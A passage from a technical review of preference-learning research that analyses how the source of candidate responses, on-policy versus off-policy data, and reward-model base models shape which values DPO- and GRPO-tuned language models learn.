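This closely resembles the invented example with a devout pool and a secular pool. When one model supplies the candidates in the usual way, judges with opposite views on tradition produce almost the same policy. With the diverse-values prompt, their policies differ by about 50 points, so the interaction is also about 50 points. The published standard errors are around 1 point or less. They appear to cover only the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs, but that variation seems unlikely to produce the same pattern for both dimensions and both model sizes.

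A win rate near 50% could mean that the tuned model won half the comparisons and lost the other half, or that the judge saw no difference. The standard errors suggest the latter. If a tie counts as half a win and the standard error (SE) comes from 608 independent prompts, the share of comparisons that had a winner is

$$4 \times 608 \times \text{SE}^2 + (2w-1)^2$$

where $w$ is the win rate. For the 8B model tuned towards secular-rational values with DPO, this gives about 6% with the usual candidates and 46% with the diverse-values prompt. In both cases, the tuned model won most of the comparisons that weren't ties. Training on similar candidates seems to have moved the model in the right direction, but on so few prompts that it hardly mattered. Many ties are also to be expected on this dimension, because the original model already leans secular-rational and many prompts have little to do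 with religion or authority.

### What else could explain the gain

Zhang and colleagues used the same judge to label the training data and to evaluate the tuned models because they wanted to test whether a model can learn that judge's preferences from a given set of candidates. The judge makes mistakes, but they argue that if a model can learn its preferences from one source of candidates and not from another, the candidates must be responsible, even if the judge's definition of traditional values is slightly wrong.

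This is a good answer to the objection that the judge is inaccurate, but it is less convincing if the judge has a quirk that favours one source. In the procrastination example, one of Llama's jointly written replies begins "As someone who values productivity". A model steered towards secular-rational values with examples from this source opened its answer to a question about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and went on to call itself a critical thinker. A judge scoring replies for secular-rational values may favour such announcements both when it picks the training examples and when it scores the result. People who hold those values may find them odd. Human evaluation would settle this, as would a second judge given the replies with these phrases removed.

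The new prompt may also have changed the length or quality of the replies, and the win rates are not adjusted for either. For the procrastination prompt, the replies Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote separately included lists of possible topics, while those it wrote together were only a few sentences long. The judge considered only values, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tuned models remained equally helpful.

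Reply length is a bigger problem for the comparison with 21 models. The original PRISM replies had a limit of 256 tokens, and the researchers imposed the same limit when testing models tuned on them but allowed 4,096 tokens in the other tests. A short reply has less room to express a value, so the lower limit could have reduced the win rates for the 21-model source. Comparing the two sources that use only Llama is fairer.

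The GRPO comparisons also differ in the penalty for leaving the reference policy. When the penalty was too weak, some models collapsed, and one group answered "no" to almost everything, so the researchers set it separately for each case. In half of the eight comparisons between the two Llama sources, the diverse-values prompt had the weaker penalty, so its policy could move further from the reference. In the other half, the penalties were equal and the diverse-values prompt still led by 6 to 32 points. The DPO results don't have this problem because the penalty was the same for all three sources.

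The varied candidates may have revealed more about the judge's preferences, or they may have just given the model better text to copy. SFT, which only imitates the chosen replies, accounted for about 20 points of their advantage over the usual candidates on traditional values. That advantage reached 32 points after DPO. The GRPO results also suggest that the text to copy mattered. In GRPO, the judge scored new replies directly and could reward any traditional reply the model wrote, but a model that almost never writes one rarely gets that reward. With the usual candidates, the 8B model reached only 51.2%, compared with 82.7% after starting from varied examples.

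Giving every model the same initial SFT on varied replies and changing the source only for the preference stage would separate the two explanations. Training separate reward models would also help, because none of the four methods does this, so the experiment measures the source's effect on the tuned policy but not on a learned reward.

The judge also applied one value at a time, like a rater pool in which everyone agrees. In a pool whose raters disagree, varied candidates would let all of them express their preferences, but a single reward model would still have to combine those preferences into one score.

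### Whether varied sets give rare views too much weight

If only a few people want a certain kind of reply, including one in most candidate sets doesn't exaggerate its importance, because raters who don't want it can choose something else. If 5% of raters prefer a religious reply to a secular one, a reward model fitted to all the raters' choices scores the religious reply about 2.9 points lower (log(95/5)), however often the two appear together.

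The greater danger may be that the view disappears from the policy's replies. Suppose the reference policy writes a religious reply 4% of the time and β is 1. After tuning on that reward, the share falls to about 0.2%, well below the 5% of people who want one. With the usual candidates, the reward model would have had little evidence about religious replies, and the policy might have kept writing them at the old rate. Better coverage therefore makes a single reward model more certain of the majority's preference. Zhang and colleagues see varied candidates as a precondition for methods that adapt to individuals or represent a range of views.

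Varied sets can still distort the result when no set of scores fits the raters' preferences. In the example with 100 raters, the warm secular reply came first when the source wrote all three replies equally often, and the religious reply came first when the stiff one was rare. A prompt that spreads its replies evenly across outlooks is closer to the source that wrote all three equally often. That choice isn't neutral, because it depends on which outlooks a person or model treats as different. If a set of four contains three kinds of secular reply and one religious reply, the secular raters may split their votes.

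Developers can check for values that the generator rarely expresses by comparing how often each outlook appears among the candidates with how often raters choose it. They would need several raters per prompt and would need to pool results across many prompts, because with ten raters, a view that 5% of people hold gets no votes on about 60% of prompts.

### The dataset and what its first turns could show

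Zhang and colleagues used the diverse-values prompt to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries as the survey. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. They were told to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might value.

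Annotators were more educated than the general population, and all of them needed some English. The researchers also used Llama to write some of the prompts in advance and told it to avoid politics, health, and mental or emotional health, which probably ruled out prompts like "I'm struggling with a loss". But annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, and the instructions encouraged them to talk about topics such as religion, family and politics.

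In the first turn of each conversation, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote three replies with the diverse-values prompt and a fourth, default reply with only an instruction to be brief but complete. In later turns, it wrote all four with the diverse-values prompt. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) uses a similar mixture for questions about food and travel. GPT-4o writes half of the candidates given only the question, and the other half with a prompt to think of different interests first.

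In the first turns, each person sees responses from two sources at the same time, so these turns can show how often people prefer something the usual source did not offer, and which people do. If devout annotators chose religious replies over the default more often than secular annotators did, that would be direct human evidence that relying on the usual source hides a preference. If both groups mostly chose the default, the narrow range of values in ordinary candidates might matter less to people than the experiment with the AI judge suggests.

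But people might choose the default for other reasons. It may be better written, because the model didn't have to produce three other replies in the same output. It may also feel more familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour replies that are more probable under a base model, even when the replies are equally correct. And people who want something different from the default may split their votes among the three varied replies.

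The first turns also can't show what a reward model would have learned from default replies alone, because no annotator saw four of them together. Researchers could collect the missing data at modest cost. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is openly available, so they could generate four default replies to each of the 2,582 shared prompts and recruit similar annotators to choose among them. They would then have human choices for both sources of replies on the same prompts.

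### Later work with the dataset

Several later studies use the Community Alignment dataset to examine differences between people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) estimates individual preferences for 2,387 of the dataset's annotators. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses 200 English-language annotators, with a median of 225 preference pairs per annotator, and *MixDPO* (2026) uses the English data to compare two versions of DPO. These studies use the existing candidate responses and do not test responses from another source on the same people.

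Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, did tune models on the human choices. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the data from one country at a time, used GPT-5 Mini to score the model's answers to 900 dilemmas, and compared the scores with that country's profile in GLOBE, a study of managers in 62 societies. Training on Community Alignment brought the model moderately closer to India's profile but not to Brazil's.

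Agarwal and colleagues had more success with their own dataset, in which language models turn a person's survey answers into a prompt, a preferred reply that fits those answers, and a rejected reply that takes a contrasting position. Training on this dataset reduced the error by 16% to 28% across five countries. They also asked people in India and Brazil whether the replies of a model trained on this dataset or those of one trained on Community Alignment were more typical of their country's values. Indian evaluators chose the model trained on the new dataset 62% of the time, while Brazilian evaluators were almost evenly split, choosing it 52% of the time.

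The weak result for Community Alignment does not necessarily count against varied candidates. Zhang and colleagues found that values differed mainly within countries, at least for everyday prompts, so averaging over everyone in a country would remove much of what their sampling method was meant to reveal. The two datasets also differ in more than their replies, because one records people's choices between replies and the other derives preferences from a survey. A fairer test would group the Community Alignment annotators by their values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a dataset, SPICA, that takes a similar approach, dividing Americans into four groups by political party and regular religious participation.

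*What do Reward Models Memorize?* gives a possible reason why using 21 models helped so little. For its reward models trained on PRISM, the strongest predictor of performance on a pair was which model had written each reply. The reward models learned to score the style of certain models higher, and did much worse on new pairs in which the less popular model had won. Training on a mixture of models therefore gives a reward model the shortcut of predicting many choices by identifying which model wrote each reply.

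Community Alignment removes this shortcut by using one model, but another shortcut appeared. The reward models for this dataset performed poorly on new pairs from less-educated annotators, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The same study also found distinctive features of the pairs much harder to identify in Community Alignment than in PRISM, probably because replies from one model differ more subtly. So a prompt can greatly increase the coverage of two value dimensions and still leave the replies fairly similar in other ways.

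*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides a more general way to look for such gaps. Its method describes both the preferences a dataset can measure and those annotators express, and the paper applies it to seven datasets. Developers could use the description of measurable preferences to choose a response source before paying for many human judgments.

### Other ways to diversify the candidates

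Some theoretical work assumes that the coverage problem is already solved. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) represents each response as a list of numbers and assumes that developers can generate two responses that differ in any direction they like. It calls generating such pairs an engineering challenge.

Several methods besides the prompt that Zhang and colleagues used might do this. *Verbalized sampling*, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), asks the model for several replies with a probability for each, then draws from that list. In *Intent Factored Generation*, the model first writes a few keywords or a short summary at a high temperature, then writes the full reply at a lower temperature, so that the ideas vary but the text stays coherent. Wen and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Synthesize, Partition, then Adapt*, train several versions of one model on different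 parts of a dataset and take a reply from each.

These methods may increase the coverage of values, but their published tests mostly measure other things. *Intent Factored Generation* reports more diverse results in mathematics, code, chat and comments on news articles. Wen and Chaudhuri tested their method on code and language understanding. A method that produces many solutions to a programming problem could still produce only secular replies to someone who is grieving.

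Researchers could start comparing the methods on values without new human data. They could run each method on the 60 survey prompts and measure coverage with the existing judge, along with length and quality, then collect human choices for the methods that do best. The methods should include an independent sampler given the same request for diverse values, to test whether the replies need to be generated together.

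## Responses from the model being trained or from other models

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether a tuned model had picked up a particular value. Most experiments on the response source test the more general question of whether a model improves more by learning from comparisons between its own responses or between other models' responses. These experiments hold the prompts, the judge and the training algorithm fixed, but the judge is always a reward model or a language model, never a group of people. They measure how well the tuned model performs tasks, but not its values.

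In most of these experiments, the "on-policy" responses come from the model as it was before a round of training, and the researchers use them for the whole round.

### Maths, code and open-ended writing

*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) changes only the source of the responses and breaks the results down by type of task. It uses 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and two starting models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT. The Tulu model had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The off-policy responses came with the dataset, two per prompt, from a pool of 17 models that ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker Pythia-12B. For the on-policy data, each starting model wrote its own responses. A single reward model labelled both kinds of data, and Li and Khashabi then trained the models with DPO.

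The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a GPT-4 model's. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. For Llama, on-policy data gave a win rate 5.72 points higher than off-policy data in maths and 7.02 points higher in coding, but 2.85 points lower in creative writing and 3.29 points lower in personal recommendations. The advantage did not grow with answer length, so length doesn't seem to explain it.

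The evidence for the losses on open-ended tasks is weaker than the evidence for the gains. AlpacaEval's prompts fall into 16 categories averaging about 50 prompts each, and a 30% win rate on 50 prompts has a standard error of up to 6.5 points. Comparing two models on the same prompts removes some of this noise, but a 3-point difference could still be chance. Li and Khashabi hypothesized that the two sources would differ little on open-ended tasks, and the results fit that hypothesis about as well as they fit an advantage for off-policy data.

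Across all prompts, the two sources gave results within a point of each other for both starting models. A half-and-half mixture with the same total number of pairs did better than either. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 6.03 points over single-source training, but this figure matches the results for Tulu alone, and the same calculation for Llama gives 3.0.

The researchers also formed on-policy and off-policy pairs differently. An on-policy pair was the best and worst of several samples, while an off-policy pair was the two responses in the dataset. If a model writes four responses of varying quality, the expected quality gap between the best and worst is about 1.8 times the gap between two random ones. Choosing the best and worst widens the on-policy gaps, but drawing on 17 models of very different ability widens the off-policy ones. It is unclear which effect is larger,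 so the comparison is between two ways of building a dataset that differ in more than which models wrote the responses.

### More variety from the same model

Li and Khashabi also tested whether the mixture helps because it is more varied, by making Llama's own responses more varied. They sampled four responses per prompt at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, and trained on the best and worst of each four. In another version, they repeatedly asked the model for a response that differed from its earlier ones, for example in tone, strategy, judgment or structure.

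| Source of the training pairs | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 24.4% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 26.9% |
| Llama, temperature 2 | 26.8% |
| Llama, temperature 3 | 26.2% |
| Llama, asked for different responses | 21.4% |
| Llama's responses mixed with the dataset's | 29.4% |

Higher temperatures made little difference. Asking for different responses left the model worse than it was before training. The reward model scored these responses lower on average than ordinary samples, and Li and Khashabi conclude that variety doesn't help when it comes from poor responses.

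This appears to contradict Zhang, Milli and colleagues, whose diverse-values prompt changed the tuned model much more than ordinary sampling did, but both findings can be right. A change in the candidate replies can expose more of what people value and still lower a benchmark score. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used a judge that selected for a particular value, so a set of replies covering more values gave it more to choose from. The reward model in Li and Khashabi's experiment applied one general standard of quality. If it doesn't favor religious replies, adding one to the set doesn't help, and it does harm if the reply is less polished. The prompts also differed, since Li and Khashabi's asked mostly for differences in manner rather than in values.

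### A model's starting point

The response source that works best also depends on how capable the model already is. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models for two rounds each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had preference training, while Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 had only had supervised fine-tuning. In each round, a model learned from either UltraFeedback's responses or pairs of responses it had just generated. Both sources used the same prompts and the same judge, a small preference model called PairRM, which relabelled the UltraFeedback pairs for consistency.

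The table shows the change in AlpacaEval win rate from one round of training, in points. The last column is explained below.

| Starting point | Others' responses | Own responses | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Llama-3 after a round on others' | +0.1 | +12.8 | 66% |
| Llama-3 after a round on its own | +2.3 | +10.5 | 69% |
| Zephyr | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
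| Zephyr after a round on others' | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| Zephyr after a round on its own | +8.5 | +5.5 | 58% |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |
| Phi-2 after a round on others' | +0.5 | −1.1 | 25% |
| Phi-2 after a round on its own | +1.5 | +1.3 | 23% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from other models' responses, while Zephyr gained 0.4 times as much. After Zephyr had trained on other models' responses, its own responses became four times as effective. The changes for Phi-2 are small enough that they may be mostly noise.

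Sun, Li and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and rarely writes responses that match them, so it benefits from varied training responses. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model can already write good responses and learns most from high-quality ones. Zephyr moves from the first stage to the second after a round of training on UltraFeedback.

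They tested this by training Zephyr on pairs that Llama-3 wrote. These responses are off-policy for Zephyr, but like Zephyr's own pairs they come from a single model and resemble each other. They are also good, since GPT-4 Turbo preferred them to UltraFeedback's chosen responses 59% of the time. Llama-3's pairs improved the original Zephyr by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own pairs (5.6) and far less than UltraFeedback (12.7). After Zephyr had trained on UltraFeedback for one round, Llama-3's pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 from more UltraFeedback data.

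In the first round, it made no difference whether Zephyr or Llama-3 had written the pairs. In the second, Zephyr's own responses added 12.5 points to the length-adjusted win rate, while Llama-3's added 8.6. This advantage depends on the adjustment for length, because the unadjusted win rates were 36.9% and 37.0%.

The test supports the claim that something besides quality matters early in training, though it may not be variety. The researchers measured variety as the difference between the probabilities a model assigns to the two responses in a pair. This measure could miss real variety, since replies with opposite outlooks could be equally probable, and it could overstate the variety between two versions of the same reply if one is longer. The UltraFeedback pairs also probably have a wider gap in quality, which could be what helped Zephyr. UltraFeedback pairs the response that GPT-4 rated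 best out of four with one of the other three at random, while each Llama-3 pair consists of two ordinary samples.

To tell which stage a model is in, Sun, Li and colleagues use PairRM to compare the model's own responses with the dataset's on 2,000 prompts. If PairRM rates the model's own responses higher more than half the time, they recommend on-policy data. The check takes about 3% as much computation as one pass of training, and it picked the better source in eight of the nine cases in the table. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. PairRM rated Zephyr's responses higher 58% of the time, but GPT-4 Turbo, in a slightly different comparison, rated them higher only 46% of the time. The judge that labels the training data can disagree with the one that scores the benchmark about which source is better.

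The check also picked the better source, or the less harmful one, in all six cases with two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Since the check only identifies which source's responses the judge prefers, its success suggests a simpler rule than the two-stage account: train on the better writer's responses. This rule is incomplete, because Llama-3's responses were better than UltraFeedback's but helped the original Zephyr less.

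### Borrowing from a smaller model

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) argue more strongly for on-policy data. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, on its own responses and then on those of aya-3B, a model a third of its size. The prompts were 20,000 English instructions and their translations into six other languages. For each prompt, the model supplying the responses generated 64 of them, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the winner. The loser was the one scoring closest to two standard deviations below the average, which gives a clear contrast without using the very worst response.

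Zhang, Basirat and Elliott evaluated the results on EuroEval, a set of tests of reading comprehension, knowledge, common sense and grammar. EuroLLM gained at most 1.7 points in any language with aya-3B's responses, and often nothing, but up to 3.6 points with its own. They conclude that the difference comes from whether the model wrote the data itself, not from the data's quality.

The off-policy responses also came from the smaller model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being off-policy from the effect of model size. The sampling temperatures differed too, at 0.7 for EuroLLM and 0.1 for aya-3B. At 0.1, a model will often write nearly the same response 64 times, so a rejected response that scores two standard deviations below the average may be hardly any worse than the chosen one. Training aya-3B on its own responses changed its EuroEval scores by at most 0.6 points, although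 AI judges mostly preferred its open-ended answers afterwards.

The difference between the sources is also small. When EuroLLM trained on all seven languages together, its average gain was 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 points with aya-3B's. Danish, the language with the 1.7-point gain, improved by only 1.1 points with EuroLLM's own responses. The larger contrast comes mostly from Italian, which gained 3.6 points from EuroLLM's own responses when it was the only training language and lost 1.3 points when EuroLLM trained on all seven.

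### The winner matters more than the loser

Which model writes the responses may matter mainly because it affects how good the chosen response is. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* ranks five responses to each prompt with a reward model and varies the chosen and rejected responses separately. All of its runs start from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

When the best of five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt was the winner, the AlpacaEval win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever of the other four was the loser. When the worst response was the loser, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the winner improved from second worst to best. The pattern was the same with a smaller dataset of human-written prompts.

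Better winners also widen the gap between the two responses, so the researchers built more datasets to separate the effect of response quality from that of the gap. When they raised the average score of both responses by about 3 points and kept the gap roughly the same, the win rate rose by 7.1 points. When they kept the winners and made the losers about 3 points worse, the win rate rose by only 0.8 points.

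A short derivation helps to explain why the loser can matter so little. For each pair, DPO changes the model's parameters to raise $\log \pi(y^+)$ and lower $\log \pi(y^-)$, with a weight that depends on how well the policy already separates the two. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so this weight is the same for every pair. If the losers are samples from the policy itself, the average effect of lowering them is then

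$$\mathbb{E}_{y^- \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^-)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. All that remains is the push towards the winners, which is the same as supervised fine-tuning on them. Later in training the weights differ between pairs, but the paper proves that the result still holds approximately when the penalty for leaving the reference policy is weak. In its experiments, this form of DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback prompts, and plain imitation of the winners reached 35.8%.

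This matters for values because a model that mostly imitates the winning replies also picks up traits that the raters did not choose. Suppose both replies to the message about a loss are secular and a rater picks the warmer one. Supervised fine-tuning on that reply makes the policy warmer and, unless it was already thoroughly secular, more secular too. The rater could not select against secularity because the response source produced two secular replies. Full DPO with both replies from the same source should partly cancel the shared trait, since it trains the policy toward one secular reply and away from the other.

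*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also proves that a DPO update does not directly make a good response more likely if that response never appears in the data. The proof assumes that each response can be adjusted separately, whereas a real network generalises from the responses it is trained on.

The model's own responses were still useful as the rejected responses in preference pairs. Using them for 10% of the data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were high quality, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when the preferred responses were poorer. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

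### Better policy, worse reward model

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) keeps the response-generating models the same and changes which of their responses go to the judge. Thirty models from 12 families answer each UltraFeedback prompt, and a selection rule picks two of the answers. A language-model judge then rates both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The researchers use each resulting dataset to train a policy with DPO and a separate reward model, both starting from Tulu-3-8B-SFT.

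Some of the rules use a third model, which takes the judgments collected so far and estimates each response's quality and how uncertain that estimate is. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in points. The policy score is the average of four benchmarks of maths, instruction following, truthfulness and general conversation. The reward-model score comes from RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can identify the better response.

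| How the pair is chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Two that are both likely to be the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| One likely to be the best, one likely to be the worst | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, with no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

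Choosing two strong responses worked worse than choosing at random. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of contrast, which makes a judge's choice between two good answers a noisy signal. The loser probably has to be clearly worse than the winner, but making it worse still adds little. That would reconcile this result with the finding that the loser hardly matters, since even the narrowest gap in the experiments behind that finding averaged 1.3 points on the reward model's scale. The theory in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also predicts that DPO learns little when winners and losers are nearly alike.

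The last row is the most relevant to the question of values. Its rule always treats a large Qwen model's response as the winner and a tiny one's as the loser. This produced the best policy on average and by far the worst reward model. No person or AI judge expressed a preference at any point, so the policy learned only how the large model's responses differ from the small one's. Pukdee and colleagues' formula for winners and losers from two separate sources covers this case.

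The high average comes largely from AlpacaEval, where the rule added 31.6 points. The rule also did much worse when the researchers replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO. Melikidze and colleagues think two models from one family provide too little variety for a reward model or for these algorithms. Random pairs gave a poor policy under DPO but a fairly good reward model, which fits this explanation.

### Rewards that work only for the policy that shaped them

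*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a learned reward can fail even though the policy trained alongside it does well. The experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run. One agent, the sampler, produces clips of its movements. A simulated rater compares pairs of clips, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the sampler trains on that reward and produces new clips.

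The rater always follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, using the same true reward, so its preferences never change. The researchers kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. They then froze each learned reward and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

Training the sampler for longer improved its own running but made new agents trained with the resulting reward model perform worse. After 8 million steps, nearly all the sampler's clips showed good running, while after 1 million they covered the whole range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained almost entirely on good running learns little about how to reach that point, so it gives little guidance to an agent that starts with random movements.

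They examined a related failure in a simple grid with two rooms, where the true reward is for staying in the inner room. The sampler rarely left that room, so the rater saw few clips of the outer one, and a single reward network sometimes mistakenly gave places there a very high score. The sampler was unaffected, but some new agents went straight to those places. Averaging five reward networks reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as its sampler. Training the sampler longer did not noticeably increase failures in the grid experiments, so the HalfCheetah result may not be general.

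A new language-model policy is in a better position than these agents because it starts from a capable model, and the penalty for diverging from the reference policy keeps it near familiar text. But developers often use public preference data to train models that wrote none of it, and a reward learned from one model's polished responses may be unreliable on another model's mistakes. A test of the response source should therefore use each reward model to tune more than one starting policy, including one that supplied none of the candidate responses.

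### Why the findings conflict

The clearest conflict is between two studies of almost identical models. *SIMPLEMIX* starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Sun, Li and colleagues start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both models begin with an AlpacaEval win rate of about 24.5%. Training on UltraFeedback's responses raises it to 27.9% in *SIMPLEMIX* and 27.7% in Sun, Li and colleagues' study. Training each model on its own responses instead raises it to 27.3% in *SIMPLEMIX* and 34.0% in the other study.

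The starting model is unlikely to explain such a large difference, unless Llama 3.1 differs from Llama 3 in some way that the benchmark doesn't show. The experiments used different judges to label the responses. One experiment paired the best and worst of several samples, while the other drew only two. The second experiment's penalty for moving away from the reference policy was also ten times weaker, so the policy could change more. Neither experiment varied these settings together with the source of the responses, so the results don't show which setting made on-policy data so much more effective.

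Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Before any preference training, Tulu-3-8B-SFT has an AlpacaEval win rate of 8.3% in one of these papers, 8.5% in another and 12.7% in a third. The gains vary much more. From the same starting model and mostly the same prompts, DPO on other models' responses added about 6 points in *SIMPLEMIX*, 9 to 24 points in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, and 2 to 32 points in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the gain depended on the selection rule. All of this data is off-policy, so knowing that a dataset is off-policy is little help in predicting how well it will work.

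Some patterns hold despite these differences. Weaker starting models gain more from other models' responses than from their own, probably because their own are seldom good enough to serve as the preferred response. Stronger models gain at least as much from their own. On-policy data seems to work better for maths and coding, perhaps because a model learns most from correcting its own mistakes. The two responses need to differ clearly in quality, and the better one needs to be good, but such pairs can come from the model being trained or from other models.

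### What a benchmark gain says about values

A higher benchmark score shows that training moved the policy towards answers the benchmark rewards, but not that the policy learned this from the raters. Responses from the two Qwen models, for example, led to the best average score without any rater.

Devout and secular raters would mostly pick the same winner on maths and coding problems, so a gain there doesn't show how much the policy has learned about their other values. Personal recommendations depend more on taste, but AlpacaEval's AI judge is in effect one more rater with its own preferences, so a policy that moved towards the values of a particular group could lose points.

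A change in values can also affect too few of a benchmark's prompts to be noticeable in the overall score. Suppose 40 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts resemble the message about a loss, and training changes every answer to them from secular to religious. Even if the judge's verdict flipped on all 40, the win rate would move by only about 5 points. If the judge scored only clarity, the win rate would not move.

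Benchmarks can still help detect two problems. If a model hardly improves with a source, even on the qualities the judge scores, the candidate responses may be too alike for the model to learn much from any rater's choices. And if a source that reveals more values also makes the model less competent, as Llama's deliberately different responses did, developers need to know this before they adopt that source.

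These experiments would need only a modest change to measure values. Melikidze and colleagues have released their datasets, and UltraFeedback's responses are also public. Researchers could have two AI judges with opposed instructions, or two groups of people, label the same pairs from each source, then compare how much the resulting policies differ. They could also run the usual benchmarks on these policies to see whether the sources that produce the most capable models are also the ones where different raters' labels produce different policies.

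## Other ways the model's own bias enters

Developers often build a whole preference-training pipeline from one language model. The model writes the candidate responses. A copy becomes the reward model, with a new output layer that produces a score instead of the next token. A second copy becomes the policy, and a third stays frozen as the reference policy.

Suppose a developer switches from Llama to Gemma throughout, and the tuned policy then gives more religious replies to the message about a loss. The raters may have seen religious replies from Gemma that Llama never wrote, which would be a source effect. But a reward model built on Gemma might have scored religious replies higher even before training on any comparisons, or Gemma might write more of them even without tuning. Researchers would see only the combined effect of these three possible causes, which can cancel out. If the new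 candidates raised the share of religious replies by ten points and the new reward model lowered it by ten, the switch would appear to have no effect.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning the same starting models on candidates from each source, as did *SIMPLEMIX*. Their results are about the source of the candidates and don't show how much the model's other roles matter.

### What a reward model inherits

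In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They had each reward model score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the words by score. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad concerns in text. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words like "freedom" and "success", and *communion* covers relationships, with words like "love" and "family".

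Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. In 27 versions that asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

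Both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models put communion words ahead of agency words, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. Among the ten top-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The two groups also ranked words for five moral concerns differently, though these results are harder to interpret. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. Those rankings may reflect how the models score particular words rather than which values they favour.

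The public reward models come from several developers with different training data, so the base model might not be responsible. But Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models themselves. As an answer to the positive questions, Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words a higher rank by probability than Gemma 2 2B did, and the reverse held for communion words. This was true both before and after instruction tuning. They also compared the two models' probabilities, $p$ for Gemma and $q$ for Llama, with the score

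$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

which is large only for words that at least one model is likely to use. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" leaned furthest towards Llama. "Love" leaned furthest towards Gemma, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

### How much preference data it takes

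Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models' rankings was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, with a gap still between them.

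They also used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. More data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. That figure is specific to these two models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the others remained at the largest data size. Two public reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its leanings too. Each combination of base model and dataset size also appears to have been trained only once, so repeating the experiment could give a different threshold.

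Even so, the version of the response-source experiment with 10,000 comparisons per source would use less data than the smallest of these training runs, so the starting weights could strongly influence both reward models.

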